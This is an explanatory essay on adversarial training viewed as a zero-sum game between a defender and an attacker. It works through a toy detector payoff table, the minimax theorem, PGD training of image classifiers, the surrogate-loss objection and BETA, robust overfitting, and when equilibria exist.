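# Adversarial training as a zero-sum game, and what equilibrium robustness values mean

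## The game between a defender and an attacker

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may label it a cat after changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice. The developer generates adversarial examples while the model is still learning and trains it to get them right.

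A defender chooses a model, and an attacker chooses how to alter the inputs. Researchers often describe this contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The description is attractive because it defines how well a defence does against the best possible attacker and comes with a theory of when that number exists. Researchers in machine learning and security therefore quote detection rates and accuracies "at equilibrium". Some of those figures are calculations, some are measurements with a margin of error, and some are guesses accompanied by a formula. The game behind them can be written as a table of four numbers.

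### Two detectors and two attacks

A company inspects incoming files and flags the ones that look like attacks. It owns two detectors, D1 and D2, and attackers have two methods, A1 and A2. The payoff is the detection rate, the share of attacks that the defender flags:

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector D1** | 90% | 10% |
| **Detector D2** | 60% | 80% |

D1 is a specialist, very good against A1 and nearly blind to A2. D2 is decent against both. (These are made-up numbers that come out round.)

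The attacker's payoff is the share of attacks that get through, so the two payoffs in every cell add up to 100% rather than zero. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that such constant-sum games are effectively equivalent to zero-sum ones. Subtracting 100 points from all of one player's payoffs does not change which of that player's options is better.

The table leaves out false alarms, but a detector that flagged every file would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. We therefore assume that D1 and D2 have the same false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless files flagged. Any combination of the two also has that rate, so the company can compare all these options on detection alone.

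*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) studies this type of choice, with a defender who picks among detection schedules and may randomise over them. One of the simpler policies it compares always runs the schedule with the best average detection rate. In the table above, that policy would select D2, which averages 70% across the two attacks, compared with 50% for D1. But the average is the right measure only if the attacker doesn't choose which attack comes next.

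### A classifier and a bounded perturbation

For an image classifier the players have far more options, but the structure is the same. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The defender chooses the model's parameters, θ. An input x arrives with its correct label y, drawn at random from the data. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input. A loss L measures how badly the model does on the result. The defender's problem is

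$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a fixed model and a single image, the attacker looks for the change in the allowed set S that does the most damage. The expectation 𝔼 averages that damage over all the images the model might receive. The defender then picks the parameters that minimize this average. Mądry and colleagues point out that the inner problem is attacking a given network and the outer problem is training a robust one.

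The set S usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Without some such limit, the game would be pointless because an attacker could paint over the dog. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, set ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a pixel can therefore shift by at most eight levels in CIFAR-10 and four in ImageNet. Any robustness figure applies only to one budget and one way of measuring distance.

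Fenaux and colleagues also define the payoff differently. Their defender receives the robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly when an attacker alters them within the budget, and their attacker receives one minus that. People usually care about robust accuracy, but Mądry and colleagues use a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead because gradient methods cannot work directly on a count of errors.

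Two easily confused sign conventions are in use. The defender maximises a detection rate or a robust accuracy, and the attacker minimises it. The roles swap for a loss or an error rate. The defender's problem is therefore a max-min in the detector table and a min-max in the formula above. Restating the table as rates of missed attacks would make both problems min-max.

In the formula, the maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker picks a new δ for every image, knowing the model. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) get the same effect in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* by defining the attacker's single move as a function that assigns a perturbation to each data point. An attacker who had to use the same δ on every image would be much weaker.

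### What each side can secure alone

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as always running D1. A best response is the choice that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the company always runs D2, the attacker's best response is A1, because D2 catches A1 60% of the time and A2 80% of the time.

A defence's guarantee is its worst result over all allowed attacks. D1 guarantees 10% detection and D2 guarantees 60%, so D2 is the best single detector. An attacker who always uses A1 faces detection of up to 90%, because the company can answer with D1. An attacker who always uses A2 faces at most 80%, so A2 is the best single attack.

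Mądry and colleagues value their formulation for the same property. If a model's loss stays close to zero even after the inner maximisation, no attack within the budget fools it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A good score against known attacks does not show that the model would withstand new ones.

In the table, the company can guarantee a catch rate of at least 60%, and the attacker can hold that rate to at most 80%. Neither side can guarantee itself the 20 points in between. No cell is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. If the company is running D2 against A1, it would switch to D1 to catch 90%. The attacker would then switch to A2, the company would return to D2, and the attacker would return to A1, so the cycle would repeat.

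A resting point would be an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Some tables have an equilibrium in pure strategies, though most do not. If D2 caught A1 95% of the time, it would beat D1 against both attacks. The company would always run D2, the attacker would always choose A2, and D2 would catch 80% of the attacks. Neither side would gain by switching. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, advise looking for such a cell before trying more complicated methods.

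### Closing the gap by mixing

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices. Suppose the company runs D1 with probability p and D2 with probability 1 − p, drawing afresh for each file. Its detection rate, in per cent, is then

- against A1: 90p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 30p
- against A2: 10p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 70p

The guaranteed rate is the lower of these two. The first rate rises with p and the second falls, so the lower one is highest where they are equal. Setting 60 + 30p equal to 80 − 70p gives 100p = 20, so p = 0.2, and both rates are 66%. The company raises its guaranteed rate from 60% to 66% by running the specialist on one file in five.

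The attacker solves the same kind of problem but wants the detection rate to be as low as possible. If it uses A1 with probability q, the detection rate is 90q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 80q when the company runs D1, and 60q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 20q when it runs D2. The attacker minimizes the higher of these two rates, which is lowest when they are equal. This gives 100q = 70, so q = 0.7, and both rates are again 66%.

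When the defender plays p = 0.2, both attacks are detected at the same rate, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The defender has no reason to switch either, because both detectors do equally well against q = 0.7. The two mixtures therefore form an equilibrium, and the value of the game is 66%. The defender can guarantee a detection rate of at least 66% whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can hold it to at most 66% whatever the defender does.

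Kandasamy, in *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, calls the shortcut behind this calculation the indifference principle. Karlin and Peres explain that if a player uses two options with positive probability at equilibrium, both must have the same expected payoff against the opponent's mixture, since otherwise the player would move probability from the worse option to the better one. Each side's probabilities are therefore the ones that make the other side indifferent. This is why the attacker uses A1 70% of the time even though A1 is the easier attack to catch when averaged over the two detectors. The company mostly runs D2, which is weaker against A1.

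Randomising does not always improve the guarantee. A company that tossed a fair coin between D1 and D2 would catch A1 75% of the time but A2 only 45%, a worse guarantee than D2 offers alone. Mixing beats D2 alone only when p is below two sevenths, or about 0.29.

The equilibrium mixture is also cautious. At p = 0.2 the company catches 66% of attacks whether the attacker plays optimally or sends only A2, although D2 alone would catch 80% of A2 attacks. Conitzer makes the same point about Rock-Paper-Scissors: playing the three moves equally often is safe, but it wins nothing extra from an opponent who always plays Scissors. An equilibrium rate is what the defender can guarantee, and a company can see a higher rate in practice if its attackers choose poorly.

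### The minimax theorem

The two calculations met at the same number, and this was no accident of the example. In any game of this kind, what one player can guarantee is at most what the other can hold them to: max-min never exceeds min-max. In pure strategies there is usually a gap, as between 60% and 80%. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that mixing always closes it. In the notation of Karlin and Peres, where A is the table of payoffs to the maximising player and x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, every finite two-person zero-sum game has a number V with

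$$\max_x \min_y\; x^{T}Ay \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x\; x^{T}Ay$$

The expression xᵀAy is the average payoff when both sides draw from their mixtures.

A picture of the detector table shows why. Plot each detector as a point, with its rate against A1 on the horizontal axis and its rate against A2 on the vertical. D1 sits at (90, 10) and D2 at (60, 80), and the company's mixtures fill the straight segment between them. The points that beat 66% against both attacks lie up and to the right of (66, 66), and the segment touches that corner without entering the region. The line that keeps the two apart is

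0.7 × (rate against A1) + 0.3 × (rate against A2) = 66

and its weights are the attacker's equilibrium probabilities. Karlin and Peres base their proof of the full theorem on the general version of this fact, that a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent can separate a closed convex set from a point outside it.

The theorem requires both players to have finite lists of options and exactly opposed payoffs. They must also be able to randomise and keep the outcome of each draw secret, and they must judge a strategy by its average payoff. But neither has to guess what the other will do, so the company can work out p = 0.2 from the table alone.

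A game that meets the conditions may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) that equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. The defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's strategy from another still form an equilibrium, so the company need not worry about which one the attacker has in mind. To compute its strategy, the company finds the largest number v, and the probabilities that achieve it, such that the detection rate against every listed attack is at least v. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the table. Conitzer reports that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding even one equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum.

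### Who moves first

So far each player has chosen without seeing the other's choice. Game theorists call this simultaneous play, even if the players choose at different times. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice before moving.

Korzhyk and colleagues describe two such systems that security forces use. ARMOR helps police at Los Angeles airport decide where to set up road checkpoints and send dog units, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights. In both, the defender commits to a randomised plan, and the model assumes the attacker has watched long enough to learn the probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that this assumption always holds. Surveillance takes resources and undercover officers are hard to spot, so some attackers will act without observing the defender first, and a simultaneous game describes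 those cases better.

Attacks on classifiers also differ in whether the attacker moves after the defender or at the same time. An attacker who has the model's parameters (a white-box attack) or can send it queries (a black-box attack) reacts to what the defender has done, and Fenaux and colleagues model both cases as Stackelberg games with the defender as leader. The formula of Mądry and colleagues has the same order, since the attacker maximises after θ is fixed. In a transfer attack, the attacker neither sees the target's parameters nor queries it. They build adversarial examples against their own substitute model and count on them to fool the target too. Fenaux and colleagues treat this case as simultaneous play.

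Does the order change the result? In the detector table, that depends on what exactly the attacker gets to see.

If the company has to announce one detector, it announces D2 and gets 60%. If it announces only the probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, it still gets 66%, because the minimax theorem implies that an attacker who knows them can't use them to lower that figure. Conitzer states more generally that in a two-player zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy in advance neither hurts nor helps. Committing to a single pure strategy can hurt, as it does when a player announces Rock in rock-paper-scissors.

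He also distinguishes committing to a mixture from using a mixture to decide what to commit to. The company catches 66% only if it secretly draws a detector for each file. Suppose it instead draws one each morning, with the same probabilities, and attackers can find out which one is running. They answer D1 with A2 and D2 with A1, so the company catches 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%, which is worse than if it had never randomised.

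Fenaux and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, some with a defence against adversarial examples and some without. The attacks did better when the substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. On undefended CIFAR-10 targets, attacks from undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by an average of 49.2 percentage points more than attacks from the most effective defended substitute. On defended targets, even the least effective defended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than the undefended ones. A defender therefore has reason to hide whether its model is defended, and their analysis confirms that revealing this alone can sometimes damage security.

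The order of moves does not matter for mixed strategies in zero-sum games, but this does not hold for games in general. In a small non-zero-sum game given by Conitzer, the first player gets 1 under simultaneous play and up to 2.5 by committing to a mixed strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues stress that the airport and air marshal games are not zero-sum either. An attacker may care about an operation's cost or propaganda value, and neither has to correspond to a loss for the defender. An "equilibrium" figure from such a model needs a note stating the order of moves it assumes.

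### From the table to trained models

The detector table gives each side a finite number of options, but a neural network has a continuum of possible parameter settings and an image has a continuum of permitted perturbations. Von Neumann's theorem therefore does not apply directly. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved that approximate equilibria still exist, under mild conditions on the loss, if both sides may randomise, though most deployed classifiers do not.

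Even where an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Developers cannot solve for equal payoffs over every possible network, so they train instead, updating the attack and the model in turn. Mądry and colleagues conceded that it was not clear in advance that anyone could find a good solution in reasonable time, but their experiments suggested that in practice one can. Balcan and colleagues later proved that alternating these updates may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game that has an equilibrium.

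The value of a real game is hard to know. The 66% in the example was calculated from four given detection rates, on the assumption that A1 and A2 are the attacker's only options. A third attack that both detectors caught 30% of the time would lower the value to 30%, and the company could not have foreseen this from the original table.

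## How adversarial training plays the game

Researchers treated classification as a contest with an attacker years before anyone applied the idea to deep networks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave each side one reply. A spammer finds the easiest changes that get messages past a given filter, and the filter's designer then adjusts it to those changes, though the spammer could reply again. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a classifier to do as well as possible when an opponent deletes the few input features whose loss hurts it most, which is already a min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues applied the min-max to deep networks, where nobody can solve either the minimization or the maximization exactly.

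### One training step

Mądry and colleagues search for damaging perturbations with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within its perturbation budget.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and shift every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest edge. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
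4. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and Π moves the result back into the allowed set.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack with seven steps of two brightness levels each, and let each pixel move at most eight levels from its original value. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, so the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 97. If brightening always raises the loss, the pixel goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then stays at 108. The attack takes seven gradient calculations and the update takes one more, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. *On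 Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) replaces the repeated search with a second network that learns to output perturbations, so the game is literally between two networks.

A cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues trained the same network design in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10:

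| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| **Against FGSM** | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| **Against PGD** | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, but its accuracy under PGD is zero. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network overfits. The network has learned a good reply to one opponent, but its guaranteed accuracy across all allowed attacks is zero.

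To see whether PGD has a similar blind spot, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that the experiments cannot rule out isolated perturbations with a much higher loss.

The value of the game depends on the defender's architecture as well as the attacker's budget. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

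### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation works

The defender wants to lower the loss under the worst perturbation, and that perturbation depends on the model. As a simplification, the update in step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives the conditions under which this is correct. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, the maximum of L(θ, x+δ, y) over all allowed δ. If the loss is smooth in the parameters and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

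$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{*},\, y)$$

The detector table shows why. A company that runs D1 with probability p catches 60 + 30p per cent of A1 attacks and 80 − 70p per cent of A2 attacks. At p = 0.1 these rates are 63% and 73%, so A1 is the worst attack. It remains the worst after any small change in p, so the guarantee changes by the same amount as the rate against A1. The company can therefore ignore A2 for now and raise p to improve the guarantee.

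At p = 0.2 the shortcut fails because both rates are 66%. A company that looked only at A1 would raise p again, and at p = 0.21 it would catch only 65.3% of A2 attacks. If it looked only at A2, it would lower p, and at p = 0.19 it would catch only 65.7% of A1 attacks. Either change lowers the guarantee. Ties like this are typical of mixed equilibria.

When several perturbations tie for the worst, the full theorem says that the worst-case loss changes in any direction at the highest rate of change among them, so a step is sure to help only if it lowers the loss under all of them. Stepping against the gradient at just one of them can fail to lower the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a counterexample, refuting a corollary in which Mądry and colleagues had claimed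 that such a step always lowers the worst-case loss.

In a talk about this work, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher gives a small example. The model has one parameter x, the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is xδ, so the worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attacker happens to pick δ = 1, gradient descent lowers x, which raises the worst-case loss. The proof of the corollary shows only that moving along the gradient increases the worst-case loss. It then assumes that moving the opposite way decreases it, but |x| rises in both directions from zero.

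In both examples the defender was already at its best setting, but a step against a single worst perturbation can also reduce robustness when there is still room to improve. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both at zero. One perturbation gives a loss of 1 + 2a + b and another gives 1 − 2a + b, so both losses start at 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 against the first alone sets a to −0.2 and b to −0.1. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the model is now less robust. Lowering b alone by 0.1 would have brought both losses down to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same flaw, in which an update that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can leave it more exposed to others. Latorre and colleagues propose choosing an update that takes all the worst perturbations into account.

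Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties are enough to cause problems because an ordinary update can change which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues found many distant perturbations with similar losses, and Cevher reports the same. But the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' training runs, so most updates must have moved the weights in a useful direction.

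### When the search is inexact

A second gap between the theorem and practice is that PGD usually stops at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the update still makes progress against a weaker attacker, one confined to a region where the perturbation PGD finds is the worst. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't cover perturbations outside that region.

How much this matters depends on how poor the search is. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal search can make the update misleading, and notes that in practice people usually cut the search short. The FGSM-trained network above is an extreme case. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a convergence guarantee for training with approximate maximisers, but it assumes, among other things, that the loss is smooth,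 and the kinks in common network components violate that assumption. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but that adversarial training seems to give good robustness anyway, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

### The objection to the surrogate loss

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object that even a perfect search would have the wrong objective. The game people care about is a zero-sum contest over errors, but in training both players compete over a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which for one input is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

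Replacing the error with cross-entropy is sound for the defender because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it far enough also lowers the error. (With natural logarithms, cross-entropy must be divided by 0.69 to be a true upper bound, but this doesn't change either player's choices.) The attacker, however, tries to raise cross-entropy, and raising an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily raise the error itself.

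Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier. With ten classes, the numbers can be these:

- In the first output, the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The classifier is right, and the loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21.
- In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. The classifier is wrong, and the loss is −ln 0.49 = 0.71.

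An attacker who can produce either output and wants to maximise cross-entropy will choose the first, even though only the second causes an error.

The ten-class example also shows the limits of the objection. If the correct class has more than half the probability, the classifier must be right, and the loss is below 0.69. If it has less than a tenth, some other class must have more, so the classifier is wrong and the loss is above 2.30. A loss between those two values is compatible with either a right or a wrong answer. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without any error, but that requires the number of classes to grow without limit. With a thousand classes, the upper value is 6.91. With two classes, both values are 0.69, so the problem disappears.

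Robey and colleagues construct a case where an attacker faces such a choice within a single budget, using a linear classifier with two input features and three classes. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy gives the correct class a score of 0.2 and the other two a score of 0, so the classifier is still right. Another perturbation within the same budget gives the correct class 0.43 and a wrong class 0.57. The cross-entropy is about 0.97 for the first perturbation and 0.92 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy misses the successful attack.

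If the worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no attack on that image can succeed. Mądry and colleagues valued this property in their formulation. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness is therefore too strong. But the guarantee is of limited use because the losses are rarely that low. The best network in the table above gets fewer than half of the test images right under attack, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest. The surrogate game is still zero-sum in cross-entropy, but an equilibrium of that game need not be an equilibrium of the game over errors.

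### A different goal for the attacker

To fix this, Robey and colleagues propose giving the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means an error. In the ten-class example, the margin in probabilities is −0.01 for the first output and 0.02 for the second, so this attacker picks the second. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on whatever input the attacker produces. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another with its own objective. The game is not zero-sum because the two objectives are no longer opposites.

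Robey and colleagues prove that the allowed perturbation with the largest margin also solves the attacker's original problem, because it causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation does. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum, but with a deep network the attacker still has to search by gradient steps. The new objective gives the attacker the right quantity to maximize but doesn't make the search exact.

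Robey and colleagues propose an algorithm called BETA ("best targeted attack"), which searches once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. With ten classes, it runs nine searches per image. They acknowledge that training this way takes significantly more computation than training with PGD. They also describe a smoothed version that trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes, weighted by margin. If two perturbations tie, both influence the update, which partly answers the objection of Latorre and colleagues.

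BETA works well as an attack on finished models. Robey and colleagues ran it on nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 models. Its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and it was about five times faster on average.

### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues make the larger claim that their method eliminates robust overfitting, which they blame on the surrogate loss. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. Developers get around this by stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training.

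The table below compares four methods of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each trained network was tested against five attacks, and the table gives the lowest of its five robust accuracies, since a defence is only as good as its worst result. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training. All four methods used ten attack steps.

| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
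|---|---|---|
| **PGD** | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| **TRADES** | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| **MART** | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| **BETA** | 44.32% | 44.12% |

The last column supports the claim. PGD training loses about four points by the end, while BETA training loses 0.2. BETA's best checkpoint also has the highest accuracy of the four on unaltered images, at 85.37%. But a developer who stops early gains little robustness from the new formulation, since MART's best checkpoint is slightly more robust than BETA's. If the surrogate loss limited robustness as much as the theory suggests, one would expect the better attacker to raise peak robustness as well.

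The evidence on the cause is also thin. In the experiment, the fall disappeared when one change was made to the attacker, but this was shown for only one network design and one dataset. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same comparisons, so it doesn't count as independent support. Whether the finding holds more widely is unsettled.

### Conflicts between training images

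Balcan and colleagues attributed the failure to converge to the alternation between attacker and defender. In *AT-Field*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for a different cause. They leave the attacker out of the game and make each training image a player. An image's move is the change it would make to the model's parameters, and its payoff is the loss on its own batch, the group of images that the model processes together in one update.

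Images in the same batch share one payoff, so they play a potential game, in which a single function tracks every player's gains and losses and gradient descent on that function can converge. Images in different batches may work against each other. Xu and colleagues argue that this happens when the network represents two images similarly but their labels differ. This is rare for ordinary photographs of dogs and cats, but an adversarial example is a dog photograph altered until the network represents it much as it would a cat. Training on one batch then pushes the network to label that representation a dog, while training on another pushes it to label a nearly identical one a cat. The argument relies on a linear approximation that is valid only for small updates.

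Xu and colleagues address this by training on the conflicting images in the same update. For each adversarial example, AT-Field finds the unaltered training image whose representation in the network is most similar, and adds that image's loss with a weight of 0.1. They built this on TDAT, an existing method that uses single-step attacks, which need little compute, and trained ResNet-18 networks.

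On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.25% to 83.07%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.33% to 48.58%. The second gain is 25 of 10,000 test images, and changing the random seed could easily produce a difference that small. Another existing method, FGSM-PGI, scored 48.60%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy on unaltered images rose by about two points, but robust accuracy fell from 26.61% to 26.51%. Training required 20–50% more compute.

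In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues matched adversarial examples with random images or with the least similar ones, and the benefit disappeared. This gives the theory some support because it shows that the choice of matched image matters, though mostly for accuracy on unaltered images. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increased that accuracy to 87.84% but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.54%.

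The comparison is also relevant to robust overfitting. Seven of the nine earlier methods that Xu and colleagues list, including TDAT, each score the same at their best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10. Most of these build their attacks from the gradient of a surrogate loss, as FGSM does. They also constrain training in other ways, so the result doesn't refute Robey and colleagues' explanation. But it suggests that a developer can avoid the late fall in robustness without giving the attacker a new objective.

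## When a stable pair of classifier and attack exists

Von Neumann's theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many options. With infinitely many options, a game can lack an equilibrium even if both players mix. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mixture one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost always. Neither player can guarantee any positive chance of winning, so the game has no value.

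If the numbers were capped, this game would have an equilibrium in which both players name the highest number allowed. The perturbation budget similarly limits the attacker. But scoring the players by the number of errors causes a second problem, because that number jumps when a decision boundary passes over an input.

Suppose a detector scores each file and flags those that score above a threshold. Half the files are harmless, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other half are malicious, and the attacker can lower their scores from 1.2 to 1 but no further. A threshold of 0.99 catches every malicious file and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so the error rate is 0.5%. Raising the threshold toward 1 brings the error rate as close to 0 as we like, but at exactly 1 the detector misses every malicious file and the error rate jumps to 50%, so there is no best threshold.

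### Conditions for an infinite game

Several extensions of the minimax theorem deal with these problems. Meunier and colleagues use one by Fan. If u is the attacker's choice, v is the defender's and ψ is the loss, it gives conditions under which

$$\inf_{v}\,\max_{u}\;\psi(u,v)\;=\;\max_{u}\,\inf_{v}\;\psi(u,v)$$

The attacker's set of choices must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and contains its limits. This rules out choosing ever-larger numbers. The loss must also be upper semicontinuous in the attack, which means it can jump up at a limit but not down. Under these two conditions, an attacker who can get arbitrarily close to some level of damage can also reach it.

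Finally, both sets must be convex, so that each player can blend any two choices, and the loss must be concave in the attack and convex in the defence. Mixed strategies meet these conditions because the average loss is linear in each player's probabilities. Fan's theorem doesn't require the defender's set to be compact, so the formula has an infimum. The defender can approach this value but may never reach it, as with the zero error rate in the threshold example.

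### No equilibrium without mixing

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied the game with two classes and no randomisation. They first noted that it can have a trivial equilibrium. If the two classes form mirror-image bell curves, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary between them. This moves the curves closer together but leaves the best boundary where it was, so neither side has a reason to change.

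Pinot and colleagues considered this attacker unrealistic because it alters inputs even when that achieves nothing. Their attacker therefore maximises the error rate minus λ times a penalty, where λ is between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of points that the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them.

They proved that no pure equilibrium exists under either penalty. An attacker penalized for each move alters only the points that it can get across the boundary. Positive points in the strip just inside the positive side are close enough to cross, so the attacker moves all of them out. Any points left in the strip are negative, so the defender's best response is to label the strip negative. But the attack is no longer the best one against this new classifier. This happens whichever classifier the defender starts with.

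The proof assumes that both classes can occur anywhere in the input space. Meunier and colleagues show that when the classes are more than 2ε apart, a deterministic classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest data makes no errors under attack. An attacker penalized for changing inputs would then leave them unchanged, and the two strategies would form a pure equilibrium. The linear game in which Balcan and colleagues studied alternating training also has a pure equilibrium. The result of Pinot and colleagues therefore concerns overlapping classes and doesn't hold for all classifiers.

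### How a second classifier helps

Pinot and colleagues then proved that for any single classifier h₁, a mixture can do better. The defender finds the attacker's best response to h₁, chooses a classifier h₂ that is a best response to that attack, and uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise.

Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of λ = 0.3 for each point it moves, and the mixture uses h₁ with probability α = 0.8 and h₂ otherwise. Consider a positive point close to the boundary that h₁ classifies correctly. Against h₁ alone, moving the point across the boundary causes an error and gives the attacker 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Because h₂ has the labels near the boundary swapped, it classifies the moved point correctly and the original incorrectly. Against the mixture, the same move therefore causes an error 80% of the time and gives the attacker only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Leaving the point in place gives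 0.2, the probability that the mixture uses h₂.

The mixture also creates new targets. A point slightly farther from the boundary was safe under h₁, but the attacker can now push it into the strip where h₂ is wrong. This attack succeeds 20% of the time, which isn't enough to justify the penalty of 0.3.

The theorem requires α to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ, which limits the benefit. An attacker can ignore h₂ and keep using its old attack on h₁, so its score falls by at most 1 − α, which is less than λ. If the penalty for attacking, λ, is 0.01 per point, the guaranteed improvement is less than one percentage point. If there is no penalty, no value of α satisfies the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee.

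Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called boosted adversarial training, or BAT. It trains one network adversarially, trains a second on adversarial examples against the first, and picks between them at random for each input. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% robust accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attacker in this test was not penalized, so the theorem doesn't explain the 13-point gain.

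### Letting the attacker mix too

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise. Meunier and colleagues answered this by letting the attacker send a single input to several places with different probabilities. This amounts to choosing a new data distribution ℚ that can be reached from the true distribution ℙ by moving each input at most ε without changing its label. The set of such distributions, 𝒜ε(ℙ), is compact and convex, as Fan's theorem requires.

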